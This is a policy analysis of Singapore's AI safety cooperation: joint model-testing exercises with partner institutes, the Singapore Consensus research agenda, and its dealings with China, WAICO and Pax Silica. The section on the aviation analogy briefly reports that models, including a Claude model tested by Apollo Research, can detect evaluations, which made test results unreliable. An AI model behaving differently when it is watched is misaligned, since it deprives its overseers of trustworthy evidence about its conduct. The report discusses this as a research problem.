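MDDI called the multilingual study a "Joint Testing Report with Japan" when Teo presented it in Paris. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025) adds that the work took place under the Network. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the summary released in Paris, lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the lead authors.

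| Exercise | Leaders | Others who took part | US role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Other Network members, through comments and discussion | Co-leader; ran the 14-language benchmark |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Input and analysis on cybersecurity |
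| Agents, 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea | Not a participant; the cybersecurity strand used benchmark code from CAISI |

The label "with Japan" is partly justified. Singapore and Japan jointly led the language half of the second exercise, and Japan also supplied one of the three sets of prompts and independently repeated the Japanese tests. But Singapore could not have covered ten languages with Japan alone, and in the third exercise Japan was one of several countries that translated tasks and checked grades.

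Britain and Singapore signed an agreement, but their closest published collaboration was the pilot, which also involved the United States and began before the ministers signed. In the agent test, they divided the subject between them. Seah and colleagues do not credit Singapore with running or analysing the cybersecurity tests, and the British summary does not list Britain as a contributor to Singapore's strand. The memorandum did foresee cooperation through the Network, so these exercises arguably fulfil part of it, but it is hard to identify any part of them that depended on it.

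The United States played a smaller role in each successive exercise. A likely reason is the change of government in January 2025, since the new administration soon turned the US institute towards national security and competition. Singapore and the United Kingdom helped to lead all three exercises.

Unlike these tests, Singapore's test with South Korea was run by both sides. In Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), each institute ran the same 11 scenarios on the same three models in its own setup, and they published both sets of results. The best model handled data with complete safety in 57% of Singapore's runs but only 35% of South Korea's. This gap would not have shown up if Singapore had run everything and South Korea had only graded the output, which is how Singapore and its partners divided the work in most of the Network's language tests.

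## China: the Singapore Consensus, official contacts and the case for working with both powers

Singapore's AI safety ties with China consist mainly of a research report written jointly by scientists from many countries, and of policy talks between officials. In November 2026 the two countries added a crosswalk like the one Singapore has with the United States. News reports and official notices about that month's meetings mention no joint test of AI models and no agreement between Singapore AISI and a Chinese institute. The Network's joint tests covered Mandarin, but China is not a member and did not take part.

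### How researchers write the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus lists the AI safety research problems that its contributors consider most pressing. The first edition followed a conference that Singapore hosted on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The second came out in July 2026, after a conference in May with participants from 13 countries.

A planning committee of eight academics wrote the first draft of *The Singapore Consensus* in 2025. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and on research agendas from bodies such as UK AISI, NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It sent the draft to all the participants, who commented in writing and in person. After several rounds of changes, the text was supposed to contain only points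 of "broad consensus". Neither edition mentions a vote, so being listed as a contributor doesn't mean that someone agrees with every line.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the 2025 text for the second edition in much the same way, with a steering committee of 14. The first edition had sorted research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The second adds "societal resilience", or preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs, and describes the relevant rules in places including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU.

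### The argument for sharing safety research with rivals

Both editions rest on the idea that some safety research is an "area of mutual interest". Companies and countries compete to build more capable AI, but they all lose if it causes serious harm. A disaster with one company's model could turn the public against everyone's, and a criminal can use a model from one country to attack people in another. Sharing research that prevents such harm helps the country that shares it as well as the one that receives it. The editions' examples include standards for managing risk, methods of evaluating it and ways to verify that others are keeping their promises.

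Both editions draw a comparison with aviation. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards, because a crash is bad for the whole industry.

One shared problem is that AI models can notice when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models, saw so many signs of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it did not consider its results reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The Network's testers saw hints of this too in their exercise with agents. A Chinese laboratory would have the same problem, and a better test design would help all of them without making anyone's model more powerful.

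The aviation analogy works less well for dangerous capabilities, since knowing why an engine part cracks does not make it much easier to attack an airliner. The 2026 edition calls for harder tests of hacking skills, and for experiments in which researchers retrain open models to see how much harm the models could do. Publishing the details of either could help attackers. Boeing and Airbus also come from allied countries with strong aviation regulators, whereas the United States and China have no comparable arrangement for AI.

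Safety can also be a commercial advantage. Bengio and colleagues list concerns about reliability and security among the main obstacles to the use of AI agents. A company that found a way to stop agents from obeying hidden instructions would therefore win customers, and it might prefer to keep the method secret.

The second edition is a little more cautious on this point. In 2025 the general definition covered research that developers would find it "in their self-interest to share widely". The 2026 definition covers research on which they can collaborate with "minimal downside risks", which is a weaker reason to share than self-interest, and the summary makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

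### Does it matter that the Consensus binds nobody?

A sceptic would say that researchers can agree on priorities every year without changing what companies and governments do. The second edition contains some evidence for this. A year after the first edition called for more safety research, Bengio and colleagues write that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

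One argument for working with both powers is that shared research doesn't need a treaty. Once someone publishes a better way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a developer in Hangzhou can use it even if Beijing and Washington aren't talking. Waiting for a binding agreement would mean going without such methods in the meantime.

This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't cover everything on the list. The 2026 edition also recommends shared reporting of serious incidents and agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk. Both depend on developers doing things that may cost them money or embarrass them, and a research agenda gives them no new reason to do so. As a partial solution, Bengio and colleagues suggest research into hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing their secrets. This would help most between governments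 that distrust each other, but they would still have to make the commitment first.

### Who took part in 2025 and 2026

Chinese institutions had a much larger role in the second edition, as the two lists of contributors show:

| People named | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning or steering committee | 8, of whom 2 from Chinese institutions | 14, of whom 5 from Chinese institutions |
| Other contributors from Chinese institutions, without Concordia AI | 11 | 14 |
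| Concordia AI, outside the committee | 2 contributors | 3 writers and organisers |
| UK AISI | 3 | 1 |
| Japan AISI | 2 | 1 |
| US institute | None | None |
| IMDA | 4 | 10 |

The two Chinese planners in 2025, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They stayed on in 2026, when Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse of Concordia AI joined them. One of the three lead writers also came from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

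The change in the ordinary contributors' affiliations is more interesting than the rise from 11 to 14. In 2025 all 11 came from universities and research institutes, six of them from Tsinghua. In 2026 five came from companies (Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI) and two from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research academy. The 2026 group was therefore closer to the people who build Chinese models and help shape Chinese policy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had staff on both lists, so employees of rival companies commented on the same draft.

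Contributors gave their views "in their individual capacities", according to Song and colleagues, and were not negotiating for their employers. The 2026 edition describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". The Singaporean government was more closely tied to the project. It organised both conferences, and an IMDA official, Lee Wan Sie, sat on the steering committee in 2026. One person was listed under Singapore AISI in 2025, but nobody was in 2026. IMDA ran this, as it does most of the institute's international work.

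Neither list appears to name anyone from the US institute. But WIRED reported in 2025 that experts from the institute took part that year, and they may have attended without being listed in the conference report. The conference website, SCAI (2025), gives a total of 111 participants, which is close to the number of names in the report, so there cannot have been many unlisted guests unless the website left them out too. The first draft did draw on American government work, as NIST's research agenda was one of its sources.

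CnAISDA, the Chinese network of institutions, is not itself on either list, but its members include Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, so in 2026 Singapore was already working with people from several of these institutions. CnAISDA has official backing, but at first its role was more to represent China in international discussions than to test models. Singapore AISI may therefore find it easier to work with a member institution than with the network itself.

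### Talks between officials

Singapore and China also have a regular government channel, the Singapore-China Digital Policy Dialogue. Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, and Chinese Premier Li Qiang agreed on it in April 2023, according to MDDI's *Singapore and China deepen exchange in digital economy*. Tan Kiat How of MDDI and Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, chaired the first round in Beijing on 27 June 2024. MDDI's *Singapore and China advance cooperation at inaugural Singapore China Digital Policy Dialogue* (2024) lists its subjects as commercial data flows and AI governance.

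AI safety has been a minor topic. At the second round, in Chongqing in 2025, Tan named it as a subject for "potential collaboration", along with AI for public good and uses of AI in industry (*Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How*). The third round, in Singapore on 22 November 2026, produced a draft guide for businesses on sending data between China and Southeast Asia (Lim, 2026, *Chinese Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang meets PM Wong, DPM Gan in S’pore*). MDDI also announced there that the two countries had jointly mapped their AI frameworks.

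The Chinese side described the same meeting differently. Yicai's *中新数字政策对话机制第三次会议在新加坡召开* (2026), which relays the National Data Administration's account, lists progress on data flows, the digital economy and smart cities. It mentions neither AI safety nor the mapping. The omissions probably reflect the agency's focus on data more than any Chinese reluctance to discuss AI.

Another Chinese agency did discuss AI safety with Singapore that week. On 18 November, IMDA met the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, in Beijing. The regulator's notice, *中国—新加坡人工智能治理交流会议在京举行* (2026), lists the topics as policies and standards for AI governance, AI safety and risks, and international cooperation. The two sides agreed to deepen their cooperation, but the notice is only one paragraph long and names no project or date. The Chinese word it uses for safety, *anquan*, also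 means security, so the talks may have covered anything from unreliable chatbots to cyberattacks.

The mapping is the most concrete result so far. IMDA made it with CAICT, according to *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (Yew, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and Premier Li welcomed it when they met on 21 November, and discussed the need for international coordination on AI safety. Singapore now has such mappings with official or state-affiliated bodies in both the United States and China.

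The Chinese crosswalk may be more or less useful to companies than the American one. NIST's framework is voluntary, while China has binding rules on generative AI, so companies have more to gain from knowing how far their existing paperwork meets the Chinese rules. But CAICT is a research academy and cannot promise that the regulator will accept a Singaporean checklist as evidence.

Cooperation on the technology itself is further along. On 15 December 2025, IMDA signed a memorandum with the National Data Administration and the city of Chongqing that includes joint research on AI and its applications, according to Lingua Sinica. Three days earlier, a senior MDDI official had attended the Washington summit that agreed on the Pax Silica declaration (MDDI, 2025). The following November, Singapore signed the Pax Silica coalition's San Francisco Declaration three days before IMDA met the Chinese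 regulator.

On 23 November 2026, Singapore and China announced 29 deals at their top annual forum, the most in recent years. *Singapore, China reach 29 deals at top bilateral forum* (Lim, 2026) describes deals in areas such as trade in services, payments and public health, but none on AI safety. Chinese Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang did name AI as one of the fields in which the two countries should cooperate more.

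### Beijing's case for WAICO

Singapore could also join a new international organisation based in China, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, with its headquarters in the city. Its aims are to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). China has since ratified the agreement. Mchunu (2026) reports in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* that the foreign ministry gave the number of founding members as 38 at a briefing in November.

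Beijing argues that poorer countries should share in the benefits of AI and have a say in its rules. When President Xi Jinping launched WAICO, he announced measures aimed at the developing world (Hsiao, 2026, *China moves to institutionalize its vision for global AI governance*). Developing countries have reason to want something new, since the Network has only one African member, Kenya. WAICO's first signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries (AsiaOne, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*).

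One clear concern is that WAICO's training will also spread Chinese technology and standards. Milev (2026), in *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*, argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without having any authority. For example, if a ministry's engineers learn to work with Chinese models, they will probably go on using them. A country with little access to AI may still benefit overall. Hao (2026), in *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*, suggests that WAICO could lower the cost of adopting AI if it supports compatible standards and wider access.

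Singapore's situation is different because it already has American companies, a safety institute and a seat in the Network. Sun Media's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026) cites two analysts in Singapore on what the country could gain by joining WAICO. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thought membership would give Singapore more say over AI governance standards if WAICO turns out to be substantive and independent. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy saw it as a way to get technology that Singapore cannot develop itself and to rely less on the United States. Analysts also warned that joining could bring American technology sanctions.

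### Singapore's case for judging each initiative separately

Josephine Teo told parliament on 9 September 2026 that Singapore decides whether to join an initiative by considering the initiative's objectives, the members' shared interests, how it fits with what Singapore already does, and Singapore's overall interests. In the full reply from MDDI, she placed WAICO and Pax Silica among many other platforms. One is the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 UN members for which Singapore started a digital programme. Another is a commission on AI set up by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, on which Teo sits with members from both the United States and China.

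This approach makes sense for AI safety because the forms of cooperation differ so much in risk. Neither Singapore nor the United States loses if a Chinese researcher helps improve a list of research problems, and crosswalks contain no secrets. If Singapore refused all such cooperation to please Washington, it would lose information about Chinese AI without protecting any American secrets.

The criteria are also so flexible that they give other governments little idea of what Singapore will do. "Overall interests" could justify joining WAICO, staying out or putting off the decision. And Singapore can judge initiatives one by one only as long as the great powers let it. The State Department's draft letter conflicted with that approach by treating a country's other memberships as part of its commitment to Pax Silica.

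Wong conceded to Singaporean reporters in Beijing on 21 November that some split between American and Chinese technology may be inevitable in sensitive, high-end areas, according to Yew. In other areas, he wants Singapore to use the best technology from any country. He gave the example of self-driving cars, which the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide are already testing in Singapore and which the American company Waymo plans to offer there from 2028. He did not say whether AI safety testing counts as sensitive. Work on unreleased models presumably would, but the published research in the Singapore Consensus would not.

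By early December 2026, Singapore had apparently not announced whether it would accept the WAICO invitation. It may face more pressure to answer in 2027, when it chairs ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar signed up to WAICO at its founding, while Singapore and the Philippines are the only ASEAN members in Pax Silica. As Teo told parliament, ASEAN has no common position on either.
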